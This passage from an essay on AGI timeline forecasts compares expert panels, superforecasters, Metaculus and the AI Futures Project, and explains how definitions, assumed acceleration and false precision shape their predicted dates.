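| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

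The first row comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the experts give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, their median date. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an unconditional chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their median date was 2047.

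The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's advances in mathematics and before METR's assessment. Its forecasts were becoming dated even during the survey. Experts, superforecasters and the public had median forecasts between 3 and 3.5 hours for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticised the wording of a question in an earlier wave of the same survey. The question offered three scenarios for 2030, the slowest of which already included AI close to AGI. It also asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, not how likely each was. Somebody could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that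 the institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2033 in early 2026, according to TechBullion, and October 2032 by late July. The forecast question's definition of AGI requires a robot to build a model car, so a system could automate all of mathematics and programming without meeting it.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts most since October. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%. Their biggest reason for the change was METR's report.

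Several extrapolations of the recent data mostly pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One extends Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them. METR considered those estimates very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Extrapolations of this kind are sensitive to their starting point. In the August version of the method for coding, the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate until coding is 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo guessed that coding was already twice as fast and that the doubling time was five months. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If coding was only 1.2 times as fast in August, the growth takes 33 months with the same doubling time and gives a date of about May 2029.

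Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, even though the same article urges companies and governments to do so. To get an overall probability, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. If that chance is 30%, and an AI better than top experts has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one, the overall probability is 36.5%.

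Other predictions are too vague to score. The *State of AI Report*, an investor's annual review of the field, ended its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report grades its predictions each year, and it judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. Without a definition, next year's graders will have to decide what the AGI prediction meant after they know what happened.

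### Definitions or acceleration

Wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. (TechBullion wrongly gives the year as 2040.) The median for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should have been close. On Metaculus, the median in July was August 2028 for an easier definition of AGI that requires no robotics, about four years earlier than for the harder definition.

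Definitions do not explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel, however. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The panel gives only about a 20% chance by 2039 to an easier achievement, an AI that beats a top-tenth professional at most non-physical tasks. The panel's limit on cost and its requirement that most members agree could delay its date by a few years, but hardly by decades. The AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows AI down does not seem enough to explain the difference either.

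Most of the gap must therefore come from different expectations about progress, especially about how much it will accelerate. The panel expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, which suggests rapid but not explosive improvement followed by a long wait for AGI. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to shorten that wait to months.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a superhuman researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027 even if progress did not speed up beyond its recent pace. A sceptic can accept that pace and still doubt that rising scores will soon produce a researcher that needs no human help, or that such a researcher could quickly master every other profession. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, for example, prefers market indicators to capability graphs, although markets are better evidence about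 the wider economy than about automated research inside a few companies.

Each side in a dispute can forecast the other's event to see how much the definition matters. If Marcus and Kokotajlo gave similar dates for the same event, their dispute was about definitions. If their dates were still far apart, they could compare their probabilities for each stage to find where they differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which agreeing on definitions would not remove.

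### False precision

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 12.6% looks like a measurement when it is the product of several guesses. Forecasters' guesses are also unstable. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one experienced forecaster described his views, then checked his numbers and wrote that his description was inaccurate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and concluded that none seemed especially reliable.

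The usual reply is that people who leave out the numbers are still guessing, and their guesses are harder to examine. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) says in its headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which would be true whether the probability were 1% or 60%. Prescod-Weinstein's statement that there is no risk of superintelligence also implies an unstated probability, and by the formula of Ord and colleagues, she would need to be nearly certain of some argument to justify it.

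This reply works only if forecasters also show how much their numbers could change. In the staged forecast, suppose the four probabilities could be as low as 50%, 40%, 30% and 30%, with a 5% chance for the slow route, or as high as 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, with 20% for the slow route. The total then ranges from about 3% to 40%. A forecaster with that much uncertainty should say so and round the total to a whole percentage. Even this range is inconsistent with calling superintelligence by 2040 impossible or certain.

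Forecasters can build a track record on the stages before superintelligence, but not on its arrival, which would happen only once. If leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed, unless a deliberate slowdown caused the delay. The expert panel's dates will look much too late if those companies no longer need human researchers by then.
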